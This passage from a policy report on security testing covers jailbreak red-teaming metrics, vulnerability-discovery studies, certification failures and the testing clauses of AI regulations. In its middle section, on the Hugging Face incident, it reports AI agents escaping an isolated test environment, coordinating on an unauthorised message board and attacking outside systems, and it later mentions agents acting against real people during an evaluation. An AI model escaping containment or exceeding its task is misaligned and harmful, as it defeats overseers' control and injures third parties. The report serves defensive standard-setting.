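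An unclaimed prize therefore shows only that the people it attracted did not win it in the time they spent. Participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 16 hours. An OC3 group would have about 6,800 hours in four months, more than twice the bounty's total. Its members could also share discoveries with each other from the start, while people competing for a prize have a reason to keep theirs secret.

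Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and now runs a continuing programme. A permanent bounty covers changes to the product, but it still needs a record of how many people tried and for how long.

The UK AI Security Institute avoids part of this problem by timing expert testers. In a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken every system it tested. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other harmful content. Over six months, the time to a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. This is a useful measure of progress because longer attacks require more effort. However, more skilled testers or better tools would shorten the time even if the safeguards stayed the same.

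These results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that two models withstood its attacks. The institute's experts tested earlier models and kept going until they found an attack that worked, whereas FAR.AI stopped after 1,500 prepared candidates.

### Scale's fixed prompts

Scale, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, used a much simpler method. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of cyberattack capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Scale sent the prompts to six models in September 2026, and an AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the two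 best stayed below 1%.

Every model faced the same prompts, so differences in attackers' persistence or skill probably don't explain the gap between 44% and 1%. A developer can also repeat the test after each update. But nobody rewrote a prompt after a refusal, and 1% of 1,849 is still about 18 harmful answers. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend tests in which the model acts as a coding agent, writing programs and executing them as it would for a real attacker, and a set of single questions cannot do that.

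The four measures can all change while a product's defences stay the same.

| Measure | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on fixed prompts | 44% of Scale's prompts | An easier or harder choice of prompts |
| Count of breaks | 62,000 in the Gray Swan contest | More participants, or prizes for quantity |
| Hours until a break | Ten minutes to seven hours at the UK institute | More skilled testers or better tools |
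| Money per break | $58 for Grok 4.5 | Cheaper access, or a better way to search |

Hours and money are the most useful of these measures for a security standard, because RAND's grades of attacker also specify time and budget. A price of $58 is within an OC1 amateur's $1,000 budget. A price above $14,000 would exceed an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget, but that price assumes the attacker searches the way FAR.AI did. Both prices are for getting dangerous answers from a model, and none of these tests tried to steal model weights.

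### Is model red teaming theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2024) questioned whether such tests deserved their growing role in policy. They examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on the purpose of red teaming, the threat model or what testers should report. Many exercises simply looked for "harmful" behaviour. Paid crowds with little time tended to return to subjects where such behaviour was easy to produce, so harder risks may have gone untested. The organisers of half the exercises published no specific examples of what they had found.

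Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them safer. They did not call all red teaming worthless, and they acknowledged that companies may do better work in private. They also proposed questions for organisers to answer, such as what counts as success, what resources the testers have and who will fix the problems.

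Later testers have answered many of these questions. FAR.AI specified its requests, its 75% bar and its judge's error rates, and Anthropic defined a winning jailbreak and reported the hours that participants spent. Public rankings can also embarrass developers, so it is hard to dismiss them as only reassurance. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could improve their safeguards, but it has not yet shown that Grok or Gemini improved as a result.

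GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, offered a common measure in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. None of the 39 systems it tested received a security grade above "Good". MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so customers cannot use the grades to choose a product.

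Most of these tests also don't penalize models for refusing harmless requests. A product that refused every request would top FAR.AI's leaderboard. The field already had several measures when Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also tests whether models answer harmless requests.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that the lack of agreement has practical consequences. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no shared scale for rating it. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic then began developing a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it provides, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use it as a weapon and how easily others could discover it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports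 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system in November. Such a scale would help people compare jailbreaks, but it would not establish how hard testers should look before they report that they found none.

Reporting also remains difficult for outsiders. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that prevent researchers from publishing their findings. Testing a model may also break its developer's rules, and legal protections for security research may not cover the researchers. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which would benefit from better access, but Barton-Cooper has personally run into these obstacles. A product with no published jailbreaks may therefore have strong safeguards, or researchers may have broken it but been unable to publish.

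## Whether testers agree and whether results predict breaches

A test report is a sound basis for a decision only if another competent team would have reached much the same conclusion and if systems that do well in tests later suffer fewer breaches. Studies of medical records programs and online shops provide evidence on whether teams agree. Whether results predict breaches is harder to settle because breaches are rare and victims often miss or hide them.

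### Four ways to search the same program

Austin (2011), in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, compared four techniques on OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR, two open-source programs that store patient records in the United States. In exploratory penetration testing, people attacked the programs using instinct and experience. In systematic penetration testing, they followed a written plan of 137 tests. Automated penetration testing used a tool that attacked the running program, and static analysis used a tool that searched the source code without running it. Austin checked the tools' alerts by hand and discarded the false alarms, which were 98% of the static analysis alerts for Tolven eCHR and 74% for OpenEMR.

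Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records program with nearly four million lines of code. They used two tools for each automated technique, and 62 students did the exploratory testing.

| Technique | Flaws in Austin's two programs | Of these, also found by static analysis | Flaws in OpenMRS | Of these, found by no other technique |
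|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 1,371 | Not applicable | 823 | 822 |
| Automated penetration testing | 732 | 5 | 23 | 13 |
| Systematic penetration testing | 100 | 6 | 37 | 11 |
| Exploratory penetration testing | 12 | 5 | 185 | 157 |

The findings hardly overlapped. Of the 1,033 different flaws in OpenMRS, about 30 came from more than one technique and only one came from all four. Even the two static analysis tools, which found 598 and 235 flaws, had just 10 in common. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013), which added a third medical program to Austin's two, also describes different tools' findings as "largely orthogonal".

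Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. OpenEMR sends all its database queries through one routine that checks its input poorly. Static analysis recorded 984 flaws in how OpenEMR handles these queries and automated testing recorded 214, but Austin counted none as found by both. A better routine might have removed most of the flaws in both groups, so the two tools arguably found the same problem.

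Elder and colleagues grouped related alerts, which reduced 787 genuine alerts from automated penetration testing to 23 flaws. At that ratio, Austin's 732 would shrink to about 21. Austin's results also varied between comparisons. In an earlier one on OpenEMR, static analysis found 61 (47%) of the 130 flaws that automated testing found, compared with less than 1% in the later one.

The four techniques agreed more on which program was weaker than on which flaws each program had. All four found more flaws in OpenEMR than in Tolven eCHR, although OpenEMR is the smaller program. Four random rankings of the two programs would all match one time in eight, so this is only mild evidence that rankings are easier to reproduce than lists of flaws.

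If a standard requires only "security testing", the results can depend heavily on which technique is used and who uses it. Systematic testing of Austin's two programs found 66 faults in how they recorded users' actions, and static analysis found none of these. An AI developer that relied on static analysis could overlook a missing log of access to its model weights, a control that RAND requires at SL1. People who use the same technique can also disagree, as the ten professionals did in the university test by Lin and colleagues.

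### A shop with planted flaws

Comparing testers cannot show how many flaws they all missed, and estimates based on the overlap in their findings are unreliable. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the flaws themselves. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 flaws related to PCI DSS, the payment card standard. An outside scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and a shop must fix 26 of those 29 to be certified.

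The researchers ordered scans from six companies as ordinary customers would. They made only the repairs each company demanded, then ordered another scan to obtain the certificate. The payment card industry's standards council had approved four of the six scanners.

| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
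| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, some of which they had missed. None detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption, and none found either of two planted flaws that let an attacker tamper with database queries. The traffic records show that the scanners had tested for flaws of this kind, so they missed them because their tests were inadequate.

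In other cases the scanning companies found the flaw and certified the shop anyway. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a repair. The companies were applying the standard too leniently, and better detection would not fix that.

Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's technology and produced the same results for a sixth of the price, so a shop that bought certificates from both companies would not have received a second independent assessment.

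Approved scanners had already passed a supervised trial on a test system, but that did not ensure good performance on ordinary orders. The researchers' shop was a more realistic check because the scanning companies didn't know they were being tested.

The researchers then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real websites that accept payment cards and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed most of these sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, but could not confirm this. The 86% figure also depends heavily on one medium-severity flaw, a missing check on outside scripts, which affected 63% of the sites. Only 14% sent sensitive information without encryption.

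These results are weak evidence about the quality of PCI DSS itself, because the standard already prohibited the flaws that the scanners missed or ignored. If a thief used one of them to rob a certified shop, the cause would be non-conformity that an assessor had failed to catch. The experiment also covered only automated scans, but large merchants need an on-site audit as well. Six of the planted flaws, such as storing card numbers unencrypted, were invisible from outside, and small merchants report these themselves in a questionnaire.

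Austin found a different weakness in a certification scheme for medical records software. The scheme's test scripts mostly checked that security features such as passwords and encryption were present. Automated penetration testing of OpenEMR found 130 programming flaws that these scripts would not have detected, and static analysis found 440. The standard was at fault, since a program could pass every script and still have the flaws. Austin recommended adding tests from an attacker's point of view, such as a patient trying to edit someone else's record. OpenEMR was not certified at the time but was later.

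In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson demonstrated cheap attacks on two certified and widely used devices for entering card PINs. Certification therefore did not guarantee resistance to such attacks, but two devices are too few to estimate how often it fails.

Software can still have serious flaws after repeated testing. SRLabs, a security company, found 18 issues in OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, after other auditors had already examined it. The critical one was a single-line error from May 2022 that let outsiders disrupt a server. SRLabs sells such audits, so it benefits from concluding that earlier ones were not enough, but the error's date supports its claim that high-impact flaws can survive for years.

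In AI testing, the closest equivalent to a planted flaw is Kaur's positive control, a model with a known dangerous ability. A similar check on people who assess AI infrastructure could be to hide a dummy weight file in a forgotten backup and see who finds it. Such assessors may first need an agreed method. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing auditing protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance.

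Researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, so an assessor who finds 21 of 29 planted flaws may find a much smaller share of the unfamiliar flaws that a state could exploit.

### Certificates and later breaches

A good score should mean a lower risk of a real breach. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) seems to support this for payment cards, since none of the organisations its investigators examined after card data breaches fully complied with PCI DSS. Yet auditors had certified Target as compliant two months before its breach. Both can be true if an organisation lets its controls lapse after certification, or if the auditor missed something.

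Verizon's finding that 100% of breached companies failed is hard to interpret without knowing how often other companies fail. In 2016, companies that failed Verizon's interim assessments lacked an average of 13.0% of the required controls, while the average for all companies was 5.8%. If the companies that passed had every control in place, about 45% of all companies failed (5.8 divided by 13.0). The much higher failure rate among breached companies is what one would expect if compliance offers protection.

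But the two groups were not examined in the same way. Investigators who know that a company was breached will look harder, and they know where to look. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 controls in PCI DSS. If each control independently had a 99.9% chance of being in place on a given day, a company would have all of them in place only 43% of the time. Investigators could therefore find a fault at most breached companies, whether or not it contributed to the breach. A fairer comparison would have the same assessors examine both groups without knowing which companies had been breached. Verizon also sells compliance assessments, so it has an interest in the result.

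### Why breach records can mislead

Even large collections of breach records can be misleading about whether a control works. One reason is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the use of the control and the risk of a breach. For example, companies that attackers often target have more reason to buy protection. The next table shows 2,000 imaginary companies for which a control halves the risk of a breach.

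| Companies | Breaches with the control | Breaches without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent targets | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Rare targets | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All companies | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

The control works for both kinds of company but appears harmful in the totals, because most companies that have it are frequent targets. The error can also go the other way. If a well-run company commissions red team exercises and also repairs its software quickly, an analyst could credit the exercises with protection that came from the repairs. Researchers can adjust for factors they have measured, but they rarely have data on how much attackers want a company's secrets.

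Under-reporting is especially misleading for controls that detect attacks. Suppose that a group of 100 companies with good monitoring and a group of 100 without it each suffer 20 thefts in total. If the first group notices 75% of its thefts and the second notices 25%, the records will show 15 thefts in the first group and 5 in the second, and monitoring will seem to triple the risk. Theft of model weights can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. CISA's red team spent five months inside a federal agency unnoticed, so a clean incident record is weak evidence that nothing happened.

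Companies' choices about whether and how to be tested also affect the data. A confident company may volunteer for a hard test, while a company with poor security may look for an easy one. Rahaman and colleagues found that Scanner 3 certified a shop with 25 flaws, while Scanner 2 demanded repairs until only 7 remained. If the weakest shops sought out the most lenient scanners, shops certified by those scanners could have more breaches than shops with no certificate. Analysts who treated all certificates as equal could then wrongly conclude that the standard does not work.

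Insurance claims could reduce under-reporting, because a customer has to report a loss to be paid for it. But claims cover only companies that applied for insurance and that the insurer accepted, and they omit thefts that nobody noticed.

For the theft of frontier models, the main obstacle is the small number of cases. If 20 developers adopted a control that cut their yearly risk of theft from 4% to 2%, and 20 others did not, the expected number of thefts over ten years would be four in the first group and eight in the second. Chance could easily hide or reverse that difference. By then the models, the attackers and probably the control would have changed too.

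Sharing more incident reports would help. *AI Security Priorities* ranks this second in importance among ways to improve AI security. The reports could explain how an attack got past particular controls, which is useful even when there are too few cases to calculate a rate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A detailed incident report can serve as the result of an unplanned test. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, which describes the incident in a technical report, had been measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to be separate from the internet and OpenAI's internal systems.

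The agents got around this isolation and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model and calls the attack an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research also investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated there, and about 700 joined the attack.

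OpenAI had relied on the isolation to hold. An interviewer who asked whether the environment was isolated would probably have heard "yes", and a passive evaluation could have confirmed that the intended controls were present. Someone had to try to get out, with skill and persistence comparable to the models', to learn whether the environment could contain them.

Two earlier incidents had already provided evidence against the assumption that agents would stay within their intended limits, though neither was a planned security test. In May, agents communicated with each other in a way OpenAI did not expect, and in early July, agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage.

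The incident is mainly an example of insufficient controls, because the agents defeated the ones OpenAI had meant to isolate them. It was also a case of omission if the designers had not considered that the models under test might act as attackers. OpenAI says safeguards it uses in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It made that judgement after the event, but the judgement supports its conclusion that separate controls should prevent, detect and limit an attack, so that one failure does not defeat them all. OpenAI now plans regular automated security tests of its research infrastructure.

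A single incident cannot show how often such environments fail. The agents began inside the environment with some safeguards disabled, so their success does not show that an outsider could have entered OpenAI's network. Some of the weaknesses they used were ordinary. OpenAI found that they had used login details that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

### Attacks that good practice would have stopped

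In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described very different failures in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which warns about attackers who use AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September, often with software designed for red teaming. None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC wrote that following best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

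AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Attackers could now find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's cases mainly illustrate non-conformity, since the victims had not followed existing advice. They give little reason to rewrite the advice, but they make it more urgent to check that organisations follow it. Passive evaluation and routine scans can do much of this checking cheaply, if the scanners are better than most of those Rahaman and colleagues tested.

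The NCSC's finding has the same weakness as Verizon's. After almost any breach, an investigator can name a recommended measure that was missing. The finding would be stronger if the agency had chosen specific measures in advance and counted how many victims had them. The finding also covers only attacks the agency learned of. Martin reports that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so the NCSC may have missed quieter attacks through unknown flaws.

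The finding may also soon be out of date. On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a flaw in the network, so the models had to find their own way in. Repairing known weaknesses offers little protection against an attacker who can do this. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, which limits the damage an unknown flaw can do, and to install security updates within hours.

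## What standards and laws now require

Most standards and laws that now call for testing let the organisation under test make at least some of the important choices, such as who attacks, which attacker they imitate and how long they have. They also use "testing" for different activities, so it matters what each text requires organisations to test.

### Attack ability, safeguards and infrastructure

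A required test may examine a model's ability to attack others, the safeguards that stop people from misusing it, or the computers that hold it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists examples of each.

| What the test examines | Example | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's ability to attack others | A joint assessment with a US agency of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking skill | The model could help an attacker |
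| The safeguards around a model | An automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks | The safeguards are too weak |
| The infrastructure | A search of the institute's own research platform for faulty settings, with the help of frontier models | Someone could break into the platform |

Developers use tests of attack ability to decide how much protection a model needs, since a model that is good at hacking is more valuable to a thief. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies have published safety policies. The policies it originally studied all set thresholds for capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks. But tests of attack ability do not examine the protection itself, such as whether the server holding the model's weights still has a default password.

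### Blanks for the organisation to fill

Control CA-8 in NIST's SP 800-53 requires an organisation to conduct penetration tests at an "organization-defined frequency" on "organization-defined" systems or components. An AI developer could choose to test all systems that store or run model weights every month, or to test only its public website every three years. Either choice would conform to the wording of CA-8, but the developer would learn much about the security of its weights only from the first.

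The guidance beneath the control is more demanding. It describes a standard method in which testers start with full knowledge of the system, and advises organisations to match the rules of engagement to the techniques they expect real adversaries to use. It also describes a test as measuring resistance within stated limits of time, resources and skill, but the control does not require organisations to report those limits with the result.

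Three additions to CA-8 call for independent testers, red team exercises and attempts to get past a building's physical access controls. Whether an organisation must adopt them depends on its baseline, the set of controls selected in advance for systems of a given importance. Open Security Architecture lists independent testers in NIST's High baseline. Cloudaware's *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing* lists red team exercises in the Moderate and High baselines of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. US federal agencies must use the NIST catalogue, but a private AI developer follows it by choice or under a contract.

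NIST defines independent testers as those with no actual or perceived conflicts of interest in the development, operation or management of the system they test. This would exclude the developer's own engineers. It does not clearly exclude a company that the developer pays, although such a company has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again.

NIST has also begun to adapt the catalogue to AI. Its 2025 concept paper, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, proposes separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. An overlay selects controls and can set values that they leave blank. The developer overlay could therefore require yearly tests of every system that holds model weights, though the concept paper does not set such an interval.

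ETSI requires ("shall") developers to ensure that every model, application and system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment. Organisations that deploy AI systems, which ETSI calls system operators, must also test them before deployment. ETSI only recommends ("should") that both groups use independent testers with relevant skills, and that developers repeat the process after a major update. A developer whose own engineers tested a model once before release would therefore meet the testing requirement.

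The developer's testing duty covers the products it releases, which do not include storage servers or training clusters. A test of the finished chatbot could therefore satisfy the duty even if nobody tried to attack the servers that store its weights. ETSI requires developers to evaluate their access controls, but they could do this by reading policies and checking settings.

A different ETSI provision is strict but hard to test. Developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks on AI, but ETSI does not say how strong an attacker the system must withstand, so assessors must decide how much resistance is enough. If the provision is taken literally, a single jailbreak would put a product in breach, and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues suggest that few products would conform. ETSI probably does not intend this, because another provision allows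 for some risk to remain despite the controls.

ETSI's specification for assessing conformity, TS 104 216, could help with that decision, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Testing in the SL5 draft

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues names a stronger attacker, RAND's OC5, than any of the other texts. It lists ten of NIST's control families, but not the assessment family that includes CA-8. It has no separate requirement for a penetration test or red team exercise, although controls in other families require some testing.

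| Control | What the organisation or its supplier tests | What the draft leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10) | Whether information can leave the system without permission | How often and by what method |
| SR-5(2) | A sample of AI chips before acceptance | The size of the sample |
| CM-7(5) | Software before it runs in a weight enclave | What testing suits a "nation-state threat model" |
| SA-11 | Components, including checks for counterfeits and physical inspection | How often and how deeply |

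SC-7(10) matters most for theft, because the draft's last defence is its physical cap on outgoing data. The control requires exfiltration tests, which check whether data can get out. NIST's discussion of the control mentions penetration testing as one technique, but the draft does not require it. A company could conform by sending one large file through the approved connection every five years and confirming that the cap slowed it down. That test would not detect a forgotten connection that bypasses the cap.

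The chip checks have the clearest conditions for passing. The chip must stop its host computer from reading protected memory, produce valid proof of its identity and settings, and reject unsigned software. These checks test whether each feature works as specified, but they may not reveal a composition attack, which combines operations that are each permitted.

Another control could give a company false confidence in its screening of outside data. A detector quarantines suspicious material, and people review either all of it or a sample large enough "to validate detection effectiveness". If the detector catches 40 of 100 poisoned files, the reviewers see those 40 and any false alarms, but never the 60 that got through. They can therefore measure how often the detector's alarms are wrong, but not how many attacks it misses. To measure the misses, someone would have to plant malicious files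 and count how many the detector caught. Thiergart and colleagues list the testing and certification of these detectors as an open question.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so it leaves out the assessment family. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, a set of US Defense Department requirements that incorporates FedRAMP High. Since FedRAMP High includes red team exercises, the complete version will probably require them too.

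Even so, there is a case for adding testing requirements now. No commercial team can fully imitate an OC5 attacker, and it could take years to build one that can. Testing therefore fits the draft's reason for giving some requirements priority. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need government help to vet their staff. Companies may also need government help with testing at this level.

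The draft also leaves much of the judgement to the company, whose chief security officer or site manager would certify that its buildings meet the physical requirements. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but do not answer the question.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for adversarial testing and cybersecurity. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must conduct and document adversarial testing of these models to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the cybersecurity clause does not explicitly require them to test it. A provider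 could therefore satisfy the testing clause by checking whether its model helps people make weapons, without testing whether an attacker could steal the model's weights.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, partly fills this gap. Signatories set a security goal that states which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code lists independent security reviews and red teaming among the ways to check those protections. Each provider writes its own goal, so one might aim to stop criminal groups while another also prepares for foreign intelligence agencies. Signatories report on their models to the Commission's AI Office.

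The Act has different rules and a different timetable for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through data poisoning and crafted inputs where relevant. Article 9 requires providers to test them against measures and thresholds defined beforehand. This prevents providers from choosing the pass mark after seeing the result, but they can still choose an easy one.

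### The testing clauses compared

| Text | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests? | Against which attacker? | How often? | What counts as passing? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's CA-8 | Yes, where the control applies | A skilled team, independent in the High baseline | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Not stated | For federal systems, the official who authorises their use |
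| ETSI | Yes, for products | Developers and operators, preferably using independent testers | Not stated | Before release and deployment, preferably again after major updates | Not stated | Developers should inform operators |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the model | The provider is responsible | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The Commission can request it |
| Code of Practice | Yes, for those who sign | Providers and outside reviewers | Those in the provider's security goal | No single interval | Meeting the provider's own goal | The AI Office receives reports |
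| SL5 draft | Yes, for some parts | Mainly the organisation and its suppliers | OC5 | Mostly for the organisation to decide | Clear only for the chip checks | Not stated |

None of the five specifies a test result that would show a whole system is secure enough. There are good reasons for this caution, because a failed attack never proves security and a fixed pass mark would encourage companies to hire weak testers. But without a stated consequence for a bad result, a company can run the required test, have its model weights stolen by the testers and still conform to the testing clause. The duty to fix what the testers found then has to come from another clause.

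Some requirements are more precise. DORA sets a minimum length for test attacks on banks and gives an authority a role in approving the scenarios. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard specifies which jailbreaks a product must resist.

### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

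Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to a model through its interface or source code. These powers are well suited to testing a model's abilities and safeguards, but the article does not explicitly authorise a red team exercise against the provider's offices and network. The Commission may therefore have to judge much of a provider's cybersecurity from documents.

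The first major case may concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, incidents that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as early as that month. The Commission had asked them by mid-October how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

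Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would apply to a model once it is on the market but not to the experiments in which it may be most dangerous. The opposing argument is that a provider cannot claim adequate cybersecurity if its own agents can break out and attack other companies. Timing complicates the case against OpenAI, since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

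### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law does not specify a red team exercise. A developer could be in breach for skipping an exercise only if it had promised to run one, which gives companies an incentive to promise less.

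SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents covers the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A spy could therefore copy a model and secretly use it for years without meeting that part of the definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

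Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors who only compare records with the developer's own framework can find broken promises but not controls that would fail against a thief. Independence does not guarantee a sound audit either, since the payment card scanners certified a shop with serious flaws.

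### Voluntary programmes in the US and the UK

The US government has a national programme for testing AI models' hacking ability, but developers do not have to take part. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the programme's framework, and the White House completed it by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The tests are meant to measure, before a model's release, what it can do to others. They could warn network defenders about a dangerous new model, but the scores do not measure how well the developer protects the model's weights.

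The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on cooperation, because it has no legal power to make companies share their models. A company that expects embarrassing results can refuse access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out this lack of power but still consider the institute highly effective, partly because its tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

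In October 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that it would help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute does not seek to impose requirements. The paper argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that some risks now emerge while developers are still building a model. This is a reason to doubt rules that require a test only before release, since an agent may have attacked someone before the test takes place.

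During one of the AI Security Institute's hacking evaluations, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It had given the agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, but that access also made the test dangerous. A law that requires more tests of attack ability should therefore also require secure places to run them.

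The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants firmer rules. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, identifies gaps that include the lack of legal powers to access models, have safety claims independently verified, require incident reporting and stop dangerous activity. A right of access to models would let the institute test their hacking ability and safeguards without the developer's consent. To find out whether someone could steal the weights, it would also need permission to attack the developer's network, buildings and staff procedures.

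## Designing tests that judge the standard itself

A regulator with permission to attack a developer's network could test that developer, but this would not be enough to test the standard. Testers might steal the model weights because the developer ignored the standard, or fail because it added protections the standard does not require. To judge the standard, evaluators need to test a minimally conforming system, which does everything the text requires and nothing more, and find out why each successful attack worked.

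Such a test could have six steps:

1. Turn each requirement into a claim about a named attacker.
2. Build a minimally conforming system, and a comparison system that lacks one control.
3. Attack both systems with testers who match the named attacker.
4. Trace each success to omission, vagueness, non-conformity or insufficiency.
5. Revise the text.
6. Retest.

The full sequence is a proposal, but most of its steps have precedents. The most developed precedent is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

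### Vulnerability analysis under Common Criteria

An introduction for developers by the security company atsec (2024) repeats the Common Criteria distinction between correct and sufficient controls. A control is correct if it works as claimed, and sufficient if working as claimed would counter the threats. An attack on a company tests both at once. To test a standard, evaluators should first confirm that the controls are correct, so that a successful attack can show they are insufficient.

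To look for vulnerabilities under version 3.1 of Common Criteria, evaluators read the design documents, list possible weaknesses and drop those that the product's stated operating conditions rule out, according to Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. They then plan attacks on the remaining weaknesses and try them.

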